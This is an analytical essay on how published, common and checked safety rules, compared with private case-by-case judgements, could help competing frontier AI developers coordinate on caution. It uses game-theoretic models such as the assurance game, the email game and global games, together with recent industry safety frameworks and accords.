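# Public and Private Safety Rules as Coordination Devices for AI Developers

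## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems compete with one another, and each decides for itself how much testing and protection a new system needs before developing it further or releasing it to customers. Caution takes time and money. A company that is cautious while its rivals are not may lose customers, staff and its technical lead, though none would fall behind if all were cautious. Social scientists call this a collective action problem: all would do better if they cooperated, but each believes it is better off not cooperating. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this idea to AI companies. It defines cooperation as maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while still competing over everything else. A short companion piece, OpenAI's *Why responsible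 AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), condenses the argument to the claim that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will.

In 2026 that condition became a subject of dispute within the industry. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes a July statement by more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies (those developing the most capable systems), who wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of several rival firms soon backed him. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, start from that episode and ask when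 profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without a government forcing them to. The answer depends partly on what each developer can know about the others' standards. Do safety rules that developers announce and commonly follow coordinate them better than judgements that each company makes case by case and keeps private?

### Four features of a safety standard

A *public rule* is a safety standard that a developer sets in advance and publishes. A *private judgement* is a safety decision that a developer makes case by case, using criteria it does not publish. Arguments for one or the other tend to conflate four questions: whether the developer has published the standard, whether it fixed the standard in advance, whether its rivals follow the same one (a *common rule*), and whether anyone outside the company checks.

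Private judgement in its simplest form has none of the four. The 2019 piece from OpenAI describes a hypothetical company with a high-performing image-recognition model that its engineers have not yet evaluated properly in the real world. Its managers fear that a competitor will reach the market first, so they release the model and gamble that limited in-house testing will be enough. The gamble may be a good one, but a rival has no way to tell.

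A company can publish a safety framework and still keep discretion over what it does. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework set out dangerous capability levels and a range of protective measures. However, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) pointed out that the framework left the company to decide case by case which measures applied at which level, and stated only an intention to match them later. xAI's risk document describes procedures that the company "may utilize". Competitors who read such documents learn which risks worry the company, but very little about how it will act.

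The reverse case is a standard that is fixed but secret. The example here is hypothetical, because a well-kept secret would not be publicly known. Suppose a developer's board decides not to sell any model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen until hired testers have tried and failed to get the instructions from it. The board records the decision in its minutes and tells nobody. This rule may protect the public from the company's models as well as a published one would, but it can't reassure rivals because they don't know it exists.

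OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, which Carnegie Endowment quotes, was both published and fixed. It allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, it scored "medium" or lower. The rule bound only OpenAI, and it was fixed only to a degree, because a company that writes its own rule can rewrite it. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so a rival reading version 3.4 has to guess how long it will stay in force.

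An agreement can commit all the main competitors to the same procedure and still let each choose the substance for itself. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. They promised internal controls, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The agreement is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), and David Robinson, until recently a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the paper that it gives the companies "a lot of freedom". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the signatories set no technical standards for the audits, named no auditors, and put no federal agency in charge of compliance.

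Three of them have planned something tighter, a joint standards body that they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. According to 李's Chinese summary of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the body's intended work includes supporting outside tests before release, setting rules for reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. If it came about, its members would share a standard and be checked against it.

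The law can also supply the check without making every developer follow the same rule. California's Senate Bill 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, but each writes its own. Even a voluntary promise may become enforceable once it is public. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes the argument that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, could punish companies that break announced commitments. The agency could not bring such a case over a private promise.

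### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers must each choose between caution and rushing, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs stand for everything the developers care about, from profit to avoiding disaster. The table shows one developer's payoffs, and its rival faces the same numbers.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is cautious | 4 | 0 |
| Developer rushes | 3 | 2 |

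Let *p* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival being cautious. Caution then yields 4*p* on average, since it yields nothing against a rival that rushes. Rushing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Caution does at least as well when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is at least 2/3. So a developer who thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to be cautious should still rush. Game theorists call rushing the risk-dominant choice because it yields more at even odds, 2.5 on average compared with 2 for caution.

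These payoffs make an *assurance game*, also known as a stag hunt, in which each party prefers caution if the other is cautious and rushing if the other rushes. Two outcomes are *equilibria*, meaning that neither party gains by changing its choice alone. Joint caution is an equilibrium because a developer that rushed alone would get 3 instead of 4. Joint rushing is also an equilibrium because a developer that turned cautious alone would get 0 instead of 2. Two companies can therefore stay stuck in a race that both dislike, even though neither is making a mistake.

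If the lone rusher's payoff rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because whoever reaches the market first can lock in the customers, the expected payoff from rushing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This exceeds caution's 4*p* by 2 − *p*, which is at least 1, so rushing is better whatever the developer believes about the other. The game is now a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party gains by rushing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both were cautious. The only equilibrium is for both to rush.

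A rule that changes only beliefs can help in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. If a credible announcement raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, caution would have the higher expected payoff in the assurance game, 3.2 against 2.8. In the prisoner's dilemma, rushing would still have the higher expected payoff, 4.4 against 3.2, so a rule has to change the payoffs to help. A penalty of 2 on a lone rusher would reduce its payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the assurance game, where caution is the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3.

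Askell and colleagues state the comparison for any payoffs, written here as *a* for joint caution, *b* for being cautious alone, *c* for rushing alone and *d* for joint rushing. In an assurance game, their condition is equivalent to *p* > (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). Trust affects *p*, and anything else a company or government might do affects the four payoffs. If a cautious developer whose rival rushed received 1 instead of 0, for instance because big customers insisted on tested products, the threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. A rule that also reduced the loss from being cautious alone would therefore need less trust to work.

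People disagree about which game AI companies are playing. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, rejected both descriptions in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025. He argued that too many players do not believe in the risks or do not mind them, and that they would welcome the better odds of winning if Anthropic slowed down. A developer like that prefers joint rushing to joint caution, so a rule requiring caution would not benefit everyone. Karnofsky has an interest in this conclusion, since it justifies his employer's staying in the race and his wife co-founded the company. But he also said that high assurance of safety would require everyone to comply with the same rules. His objection is to relying on willing cooperation, and it does not undermine the case for a common rule backed by government.

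The 2026 statements are weak evidence against his view. Leading figures at several companies signed them to say they wanted a way to slow down together, but signing is easy, and The Decoder found signatories who disagreed about the substance. One of them, a Google employee, said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

Askell and colleagues observe that a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt, because a developer that rushes now may face retaliation later. With the numbers above, a developer that breaks a truce gains 1 once, by getting 5 instead of 4, but loses 2 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. A developer that cares enough about the later rounds will keep the truce. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival notices the breach, so checking matters even where no authority punishes anyone.

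### Common knowledge, conditional commitments and safety frameworks

Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Suppose developers A and B have each privately decided to be cautious if the other is. Neither decision helps, because neither company knows of the other's. If a departing employee then tells A about B's decision, B still has as much reason as before to fear that A will rush. A knows this, so it must wonder whether B will be cautious after all. A statement that both make in front of each other removes these doubts. OpenAI urged in 2019 that the shared interest in cooperation be made common knowledge, and John Schulman, a prominent AI researcher who signed the July 2026 statement, saw its main value in shared awareness of the need to coordinate. A well-known rule may also become a focal point, the outcome people expect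 one another to choose because it stands out. But a public commitment can leave a lot unknown. After the ceremony at the White House, all six signatories knew that all six had signed, but they knew little more than before about when any of them would hold back a model.

A *conditional commitment*, which has the form "if the model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop", carries more information. An example from the Carnegie Endowment concerns a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may offer the model only if determined users reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. If the developer cannot meet those conditions, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. People who disagree about how soon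 the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment, since it requires little beyond testing until the capability appears. Because tests are imperfect, the developer can leave a buffer and act when results suggest the capability is near. OpenAI used that kind of reasoning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026), which announced that the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack skills in its published framework. The condition in all these cases concerns the model, so it does not settle whether a developer would keep its promise after a rival had dropped its own.

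Developers collect such commitments in a *safety framework*, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies. A framework typically describes threshold capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks or the automation of AI research, and specifies when and how thoroughly the company will test for them. It also sets out security for the model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run a stolen copy), restrictions on use, conditions for halting release or development, and provisions for oversight and for revising the document. METR found safeguards on deployment, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine,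 and conditions for halting development in eight. These counts show only whether a framework includes an element, not how strict it is. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on OpenAI's 2025 revision, complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

### What each kind of evidence can show

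Theory can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions and which assumption it depends on. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, of racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when disaster risk is low, both are when it is intermediate, and only pacing is when it is high. Pacing becomes harder to sustain if each firm can hide its internal capabilities for a while. We cannot learn from the model which of these conditions holds today. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. One of them, a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, is a judgement taken from another group's worked example, and every percentage the paper's model produces depends on it.

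Simple games also leave out much of how real companies behave. Askell and colleagues concede that companies can be more or less cautious, can cut corners without meaning to, and can misread one another's conduct, so nobody can draw a clear line between keeping an agreement and breaking it.

In a laboratory, an experimenter can keep the payoffs fixed and change only whether the players' messages are public. The AI industry will never provide that comparison, but the laboratory is less realistic. Volunteers play for modest sums over an hour or two, have no investors, and know the payoffs exactly, whereas AI companies disagree about theirs.

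Other industries provide evidence involving real money, long periods and actual accidents, but the cases differ in many ways at once. Askell and colleagues report that observers generally rate the American nuclear industry's self-regulation above the chemical industry's, and suggest this may be because a government regulator backs the nuclear scheme. If so, the comparison is much better evidence about outside enforcement than about the effect of publishing a rule.

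The AI companies' own documents are the most direct evidence. They record what a company promised and when it changed the wording, but they show much less about what it does in practice. OpenAI (2026), introducing a governance framework written to match new legal requirements, referred to internal practices that go beyond the law. Outsiders can verify such practices only as far as the company lets them. A simple count of known failures would make public rules look worse than they are when compared with private judgement, because critics can quote a published promise that a company breaks, while usually nobody finds out when it abandons a private resolution.

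## How a public rule can move developers from rushing to caution

In the assurance game above, two developers who are both rushing will switch to caution only if each thinks the other is at least 2/3 likely to switch at the same time. Economists and philosophers have proposed several possible sources for this belief, and they disagree about whether an announcement is enough to create it.

### Focal points, conventions and publicity

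The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate without talking. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) made focal points a standard idea in the social sciences. In a passage that *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reproduces, a man loses his wife in a department store without having agreed on a meeting place. Schelling thinks they will probably find each other, because each will think of a place so obvious that each is sure the other is sure of it. He also gave people a map and asked them to choose a meeting point without contacting their partner. Seven out of eight managed to meet at the bridge, according to Colwell, who retells the experiment on his website. The bridge only had to stand out and be a place each person expected the other to notice, even if another spot was more convenient.

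Developers that all want to be cautious have a similar problem, because they may disagree about what caution requires. One company might consider four weeks of testing enough while another insists on twelve, and each may then suspect the other of stalling or cutting corners. A published rule with a specific threshold, such as OpenAI's original rule against deploying any model it scored above "medium" risk, gives them something to converge on. Even a sincere promise to take appropriate measures is too vague to do this.

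Developers may need a rule to reach joint caution even when it is the best outcome for everyone. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) reject the argument that players will choose the best joint outcome because it stands out, since this comes close to assuming that the group reasons as one. They describe a bet that pays $10,000 if a second person accepts a similar bet and costs $90,000 if that person declines. Both would gain if both accepted, but Van Damme and Carlsson expect many people to hesitate, even if the two could talk first.

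David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how a solution lasts once people have found it. Lewis defines a convention as a regularity in how people behave when the same coordination problem keeps recurring. Everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do, and all of this is common knowledge. Driving on the left in Britain is a convention, and a driver there has a good reason to keep left even when no police officer is watching. But rushing can also be a convention among developers. If they have released models quickly for years, they expect speed from one another, and a new safety rule has to overcome that precedent before it can set a new one.

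Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, argues that public ceremonies help people coordinate because each participant can see that the others are watching too. *From weddings to football, the value of communal activities* illustrates this with a presidential inauguration, where the president's words matter less than everyone knowing that everyone else has seen the event. In an essay for CASBS, a research centre at Stanford, Chwe recalls that researchers studying collective action used to focus on free riding and neglect how people communicate. His argument applies to the assurance game, but much less to the prisoner's dilemma, where free riding is the obstacle.

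A public announcement can matter even when everyone already knows its content. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student already knows that the instructor will be late, so they learn from an open announcement only that the others know it too.

### A signal that both developers want to obey

The game theorist Robert Aumann formalized coordination on a signal as *correlated equilibrium*. A signal outside the players' control, such as a traffic light, indicates what each should do, and each does best by obeying as long as it expects the others to obey. Suppose an outside laboratory tests for a dangerous capability and publishes the result, and both developers have adopted a rule that requires caution after a positive result and allows rushing after a negative one. A developer that expects its rival to obey gets 4 from caution and 3 from rushing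 after a positive result, and 0 from caution and 2 from rushing after a negative one. Both therefore obey in either case without being forced.

If each developer runs its own test and keeps the result secret, the results may differ. Suppose B would follow its own test, but B's test is positive only 60 percent of the time when A's is. After a positive test, A then expects a payoff of 2.4 from caution and 2.6 from rushing, so it ignores the warning. A public result removes this problem because both developers act on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, even a public signal fails, because a developer told to be cautious gets 5 by disobeying and 4 by obeying.

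A promise is a weaker signal than a test result because the developer chooses what to promise. In the assurance game, a developer that secretly intends to rush gets 3 if its rival is cautious and 2 if its rival rushes. It therefore wants its rival to expect caution from it, and will make the same promise as an honest developer. Aumann raised this difficulty in 1990. Publishing a promise does not make the intention behind it common knowledge. But if customers or a court impose a penalty of 1 on a developer that breaks a published promise while its rival stays cautious, the lone rusher's payoff falls from 3 to 2, and a developer that intends to rush no longer gains from misleading its rival. The penalty also reduces the trust needed for caution from 2/3 to 1/2. Outsiders can impose this penalty only for a promise they know about.

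### Why private assurances can fail

Two developers may not be able to reach the same understanding privately, however many assurances they exchange. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives a paradoxical example where no finite number of messages is enough. With the developers' payoffs, the example works as follows.

A new kind of model is either harmless or dangerous, with equal probability. If it is harmless, each developer gains at least 1 by rushing, whatever its rival does. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the assurance game. Only developer A learns which is true. If A learns that the model is dangerous, its computer automatically sends B a private message. B's computer confirms that the message has arrived, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 percent chance of being lost.

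A rushes if the model is harmless. If B has received nothing, the model is about 99 percent likely to be harmless, so B rushes as well. Now suppose A learns of danger and sends its message but gets no confirmation. Either the message or B's confirmation was lost. A lost message is slightly more likely, with probability 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 50.25 percent, because B sends a confirmation only if the message arrives. B rushes if the message never arrived, so A thinks B is at most 49.75 percent likely to be cautious. This is well below the 2/3 A needs to be cautious itself, so A rushes.

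B is in the same position when it has received the message but no reply to its confirmation. Its confirmation was probably lost, in which case A is rushing for the reason just given, so B rushes too. The same argument applies after every further confirmation. If the model is dangerous, there is a 90 percent chance that the first ten messages all arrive. Both developers would then know of the danger, and each would know that the other knew, and so on for several more levels, but both would still rush.

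A public announcement of the danger removes the doubt about which message arrived last. Joint caution becomes an equilibrium again, although joint rushing remains one too. The announcement does not have to be certain to reach everyone. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players symmetrically, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough for the payoffs. In the developers' game, a company that has heard from the mediator needs only a 2/3 chance that its rival has heard too in order to choose caution. If failures are independent, each message could fail up to a third of the time. An auditor or a joint standards body could act as the mediator.

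Meetings among only some of the developers may not be enough to move them all to caution. *Faulty Communication* finds that coordination can still fail when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A developer may know what was agreed at its own meeting and still doubt what the developers at another meeting believe.

But real people do not reason as deeply as Rubinstein's argument requires. Each confirmation requires another step of reasoning, and an executive who thinks only three steps ahead may treat the tenth confirmation as conclusive. If both developers reason this way, and each expects the other to, private assurances can work. The game is therefore weak evidence that actual companies could never reach a private understanding.

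The result also depends on how confident a developer must be that the other will be cautious before it chooses caution itself. A rushes after its first unanswered message because it needs a 2/3 chance that B will be cautious, and the chance is slightly less than 1/2. If A needed only a 1/3 chance, it could be cautious at that point, and the argument could not begin.

### What happens when developers are slightly unsure of the payoffs

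Rushing is risk-dominant because it has the higher expected payoff when the other developer is equally likely to rush or be cautious. Equivalently, a developer loses 1 by being the only one to abandon joint caution, but 2 by being the only one to abandon joint rushing. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the concept of *risk dominance*, still ranked the equilibrium with higher payoffs first when it was not the risk-dominant one, although van Damme and Carlsson note that Harsanyi and Selten knew this ranking was hard to justify.

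In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) gave a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In a *global game*, players are unsure of the payoffs, and each has a private estimate with a small error. They showed that in games with two players and two actions, repeatedly ruling out inferior choices leaves only the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink towards zero.

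Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, analyze a simple case that also applies to the developers. Suppose θ measures the advantage of caution. A cautious developer gets 3 + θ if its rival is cautious and θ − 1 if its rival rushes, while a developer that rushes gets 3 or 2, respectively, as before. At θ = 1, these are the original payoffs. Whatever the rival does, rushing is better if θ is below 0, and caution is better if θ is above 3. When θ is between 0 and 3 and everyone knows it exactly, joint caution and joint rushing are both equilibria.

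Suppose each developer has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ and no prior reason to expect one value over another. A developer whose estimate is below 0 rushes. One whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects the rival to rush with a probability of at least one half. At even odds, caution yields θ − 1.5 more than rushing, which is negative here, so this developer rushes too. The same holds for an estimate slightly above 0. Repeating this reasoning raises the boundary below which developers rush until it reaches 1.5. Starting from 3, similar reasoning lowers the boundary above which developers are cautious until it also reaches 1.5. Each developer is therefore cautious if its estimate is above 1.5 and rushes if it is below. At the original payoffs, θ is 1 and both rush, however small the errors are.

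Van Damme and Carlsson explain this with the hunters in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. A hunter who sees few hares would rather keep hunting the stag, but he leaves because another hunter may have seen more hares, or may fear that a third has. For an AI developer, the hare could be a large contract that goes to whichever company is first to market. The developer might decide that the contract is not worth the risk and still worry that a rival has decided otherwise.

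The objection about depth of reasoning is weaker against this conclusion than against Rubinstein's. Morris and Shin point out that players need only treat every possible share of cautious opponents as equally likely and choose the best response, which doesn't require a long chain of reasoning. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* also reports strong experimental support for the approach.

Joint caution can become much harder to reach as the number of developers grows. Suppose rushing yields a fixed payoff, while caution yields 1 if every developer is cautious and 0 otherwise. Under van Damme and Carlsson's formula, two developers settle on caution if the payoff from rushing is less than 1/2, but six do so only if it is less than 1/6. If the payoff from caution instead rises in proportion to the number of cautious developers, the cutoff for six is 7/12. A rule that does some good under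 partial compliance is therefore much easier to sustain than one that fails if a single developer defects.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider a game in which each player has a small, independent chance of facing a private temptation too strong to resist. If that chance is 2 percent for each of six developers, joint caution can survive whenever the ordinary payoff from rushing is below about 0.90, even if caution succeeds only when all six choose it. AI companies face both kinds of uncertainty. Their information about the market and the danger is similar but imperfect, as in the global game, while an investor's sudden demand for revenue may affect only one of them. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* extends the original result to many players and actions, but finds that the outcome may then depend on the details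 of the errors in players' information.

Global games also suggest that being conspicuous may not be enough for an announcement to work. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, study currency crises, in which traders gain by selling a currency if enough others sell. They find that noisy private information still leads to a single outcome when traders can also see public signals unrelated to the payoffs. By analogy, a ceremony that gave AI developers no information about costs, dangers or penalties would leave them rushing. *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games* notes that public information about the payoffs, by contrast, can bring back several equilibria, and a focal point could then select one of them. So a safety rule is more likely to work if it comes with published test results, or if breaking it carries a heavy penalty, than if it is only well known.

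### Protecting the developer that complies alone

A developer needs less trust in its rival to choose caution when the payoff for being the only cautious developer is higher. This payoff, which has been 0 so far, is now *c*. Caution has an expected payoff of 4*p* + *c*(1 − *p*), while rushing still yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). For any *c* up to 2, caution is at least as good when *p* ≥ (2 − *c*)/(3 − *c*). The threshold is 1/2 at *c* = 1, so caution becomes risk-dominant once *c* exceeds 1. At *c* = 1.5, the developer needs only a 1/3 chance that its rival will be cautious, and at *c* = 2 it needs no trust.

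Askell and colleagues list five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. *High trust* means a higher *p*, and each of the other four factors corresponds to one of the four payoffs. The table starts from the threshold of 2/3 and shows how much trust a developer needs to choose caution when one payoff improves and the other three stay the same.

| Factor | Payoff that changes | Trust needed after a change of 1 | Trust needed after a change of 2 |
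|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Joint caution rises from 4 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Low exposure | Caution alone rises from 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone falls from 3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
| Shared downside | Joint rushing falls from 2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The first unit of change has the same effect whether it rewards joint caution or protects a lone complier, but the effect of the second depends on which it does. A reward for joint caution helps a developer only if its rival is cautious too, so the developer always needs some trust before it will count on the reward. Protection for a lone complier helps in the case the developer fears, where it is cautious and its rival rushes. Once caution alone is worth as much as joint rushing, the developer no longer has reason to fear being the only one to comply.

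Shared downside is less reliable than the table suggests, because the table applies it only to the payoff from joint rushing. A disaster caused by a reckless rival might also hurt the cautious developer, for instance by turning the public against the whole industry. If it reduced the payoffs from joint rushing and from being cautious alone by 1 each, the threshold would remain at 2/3, so fear of a shared catastrophe does not by itself make it safer to be cautious alone.

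OpenAI gave examples from other industries in 2019. Electronics manufacturers had to adopt lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that complied had low exposure, meaning it lost little if a competitor kept using lead. Makers of USB connectors have low advantage, meaning they gain little by departing from the standard, because their products would no longer fit most devices. Big customers that insisted on tested models would protect a cautious AI developer in a similar way, but they cannot require models to meet criteria that a company keeps private.

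Trust and payoffs also affect each other. When a company sees its rival's exposure fall, it has more reason to expect that rival to be cautious, so its trust rises. Askell and colleagues recommend that companies open up to scrutiny gradually, because smaller steps leave less to gain from cheating at any one stage. For example, developers could first publish test results for models already on sale, and later for models still in development.

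### Public signals can also start a race

The theory of coordination gives no reason to expect publicity to favour the safe outcome. Chwe writes that people are more willing to support a system, "either existing or insurgent", when others support it too. Joint rushing is also an equilibrium of the assurance game, so a developer that expects its rival to obey a public call to rush will obey it too.

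In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) cite real calls to win the AI race. Sergey Brin of Google urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win it, and the White House's July 2025 plan stressed American leadership. Their model has two countries, each of which can develop AI at a normal pace or accelerate at the expense of safety. They argue that the incentives to accelerate persist until coordination is based on common knowledge of the risks. But calls to win the race create common knowledge of the prize. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that adversarial talk about AI development can become self-fulfilling.

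Even a successful call for caution can backfire if the payoffs are different. Suppose each developer still gets 4 if both are cautious and 2 if both rush, but a lone rusher gets 5 and a lone cautious developer gets 3, perhaps because a second reckless company would make a disaster much more likely. Each developer then wants to do the opposite of its rival. It is cautious if it thinks the probability that its rival will be cautious is below 1/2, and rushes if it thinks the probability is higher. A credible public rule that raised this probability from 0.4 to 0.8 would move it from caution to rushing. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception and do not claim that greater trust helps in every game.

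Publicity also spreads the news when a developer abandons a rule. If a developer quietly drops a private standard, its rivals may stay cautious for months because they have not noticed, but if it publicly withdraws from a common rule, they all lose confidence on the same day, and each knows that the others have too. Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, since it can stop a mistake or misunderstanding from setting off a spiral of distrust. A common rule could give a developer a fixed period to correct a breach before the others relax their safeguards.

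## When more public information does harm

The case for publicity so far depends on developers publishing roughly correct information and acting more safely because they know it. Either assumption can fail. A wrong published figure can mislead everyone at once, and accurate news about a rival's progress can lead a developer to cut corners.

### A mistake that everyone copies

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study people who want to be right but also to do what others do. AI developers could be in that position when they set capability thresholds. Suppose models become dangerous at some level θ of a capability, and each developer must choose the level at which its strongest safeguards begin. It wants its threshold to be close to θ but also to its rivals' thresholds, because being stricter than they are loses it sales and being laxer attracts blame. If *r*,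 a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it puts on matching the others, its best threshold is (1 − *r*) times its estimate of θ plus *r* times its estimate of the average threshold.

Each developer has two estimates of θ, one published by a standards body and one from its own unpublished tests, each with a separate random error. Morris and Shin measure the quality of each estimate by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Public precision is α and private precision is β. A developer that cared only about accuracy would give the public estimate a weight of α/(α + β). But the public estimate also helps predict what rivals will do, since they have all read it, so in equilibrium its weight rises to α/(α + β(1 − *r*)).

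With *r* = 0.75, β = 1 and α = 1/8, developers give the public estimate a weight of 1/3, although a weight of 1/9 would make their thresholds most accurate. The average squared error of the thresholds is then 4/3, whereas it would be 1 if the standards body had published nothing. Each developer is still reasoning correctly, because it is right to rely on the public estimate this much as long as the others do.

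In general, the average squared error is [α + β(1 − *r*)²] / [α + β(1 − *r*)]². Differentiating this with respect to α shows that more precise public information increases the error only if α < β(2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*). When *r* is 1/2 or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so better public information always reduces the error. Better private information reduces it at every value of *r*.

A badly chosen public threshold could therefore lead every developer to make the same mistake. For example, a standard might measure biological danger by a written exam when the real danger lies in a model's ability to help someone whose experiment keeps failing. Developers that follow the standard would all focus on exam scores. Morris and Shin add that people who give their private information little weight also have less reason to gather it. Companies might then cut back on the tests that could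 have exposed the flaw.

Whether a shared mistake is worse than scattered ones depends on how disasters happen. Suppose six developers choose thresholds independently, and each is equally likely to be too lax or too strict. The chance that all six are too lax is 1/64, but the chance that at least one is too lax is 63/64. If all six adopt one public threshold that is equally likely to be too lax or too strict, both chances are 1/2. A common threshold is therefore safer if one lax developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, while independent thresholds are safer if the main danger is that the whole industry overlooks the same risk.

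### How narrow the case is

Svensson (2006), in *Social Value of Public Information*, kept the model unchanged and asked how often the harmful condition would hold. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is largest at *r* = 0.75, where it equals 1/8. Even then, extra precision does harm only if the public information is less than one eighth as precise as one person's private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private firm. He concluded that the model actually supports transparency.

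The figure of one eighth applies to small improvements in information that is already public. The decision whether to publish at all depends on a different condition, which Svensson also gives. Publishing is better than silence if α is greater than β(2*r* − 1). At *r* = 0.75, the public estimate must be more than half as precise as a private one. If it is only a quarter as precise, small improvements help, but the developers would still do better without the estimate. Svensson argues that complete silence is impossible because some public information always exists.

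Morris, Shin and Tong (2006), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted Svensson's conclusions but pointed out that when people care mostly about matching one another, a public estimate may need to be fairly precise before publishing it helps. If the weight people put on matching, *r*, is 0.95, the public estimate must be at least 90 percent as precise as a private one.

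Svensson's comparison with central banks may not carry over to AI. A company that has just built a model can know more about it than any outside body. But an outside body can combine what several companies know. If six developers gave it equally precise results with independent errors, the average would be six times as precise as any single result, which exceeds the threshold at every value of *r*.

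Developers' errors may not be independent, however, because companies often rely on the same tests. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a flawed conventional wisdom has affected everyone's private estimates. An authority can publish an independent estimate alone or combine it with a second one that contains the shared flaw. Combining them halves the variance of the public error. Yet with *r* = 0.5 and a strong flaw in the second estimate, people's average squared error rises from 0.347 to 0.389, because the published estimate now contains the same flaw as their private ones. If the second estimate contains only half as much of the flaw, the average squared error falls to 0.2, and Svensson considers this case more sensible. A standards body could avoid the problem by running its own tests instead of averaging the companies' benchmarks.

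A body that publishes safety thresholds would also have to be careful about what it learns from developers' behavior. Morris and colleagues warn that a central bank that successfully shapes market expectations may look to the market for guidance and find only its own views repeated back. Similarly, if six developers adopt a published threshold, their agreement is not evidence that the threshold is right.

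A more basic objection is that Morris and Shin's measure of harm doesn't suit AI developers. In their model, one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so society gets nothing from coordination. In the developers' assurance game, society benefits from coordination, since two cautious developers receive 8 between them, while one cautious and one rushing developer receive 3. Paying extra attention to a public rule is less of a mistake when the matching itself prevents harm. Morris and colleagues agree that the right measure of welfare depends on the context, and they cite models with other measures that reach different conclusions. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) confirms that people respond more strongly to public information when they want to match one another, which makes the overall outcome more volatile, though experiments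 are needed to measure how strongly real people respond.

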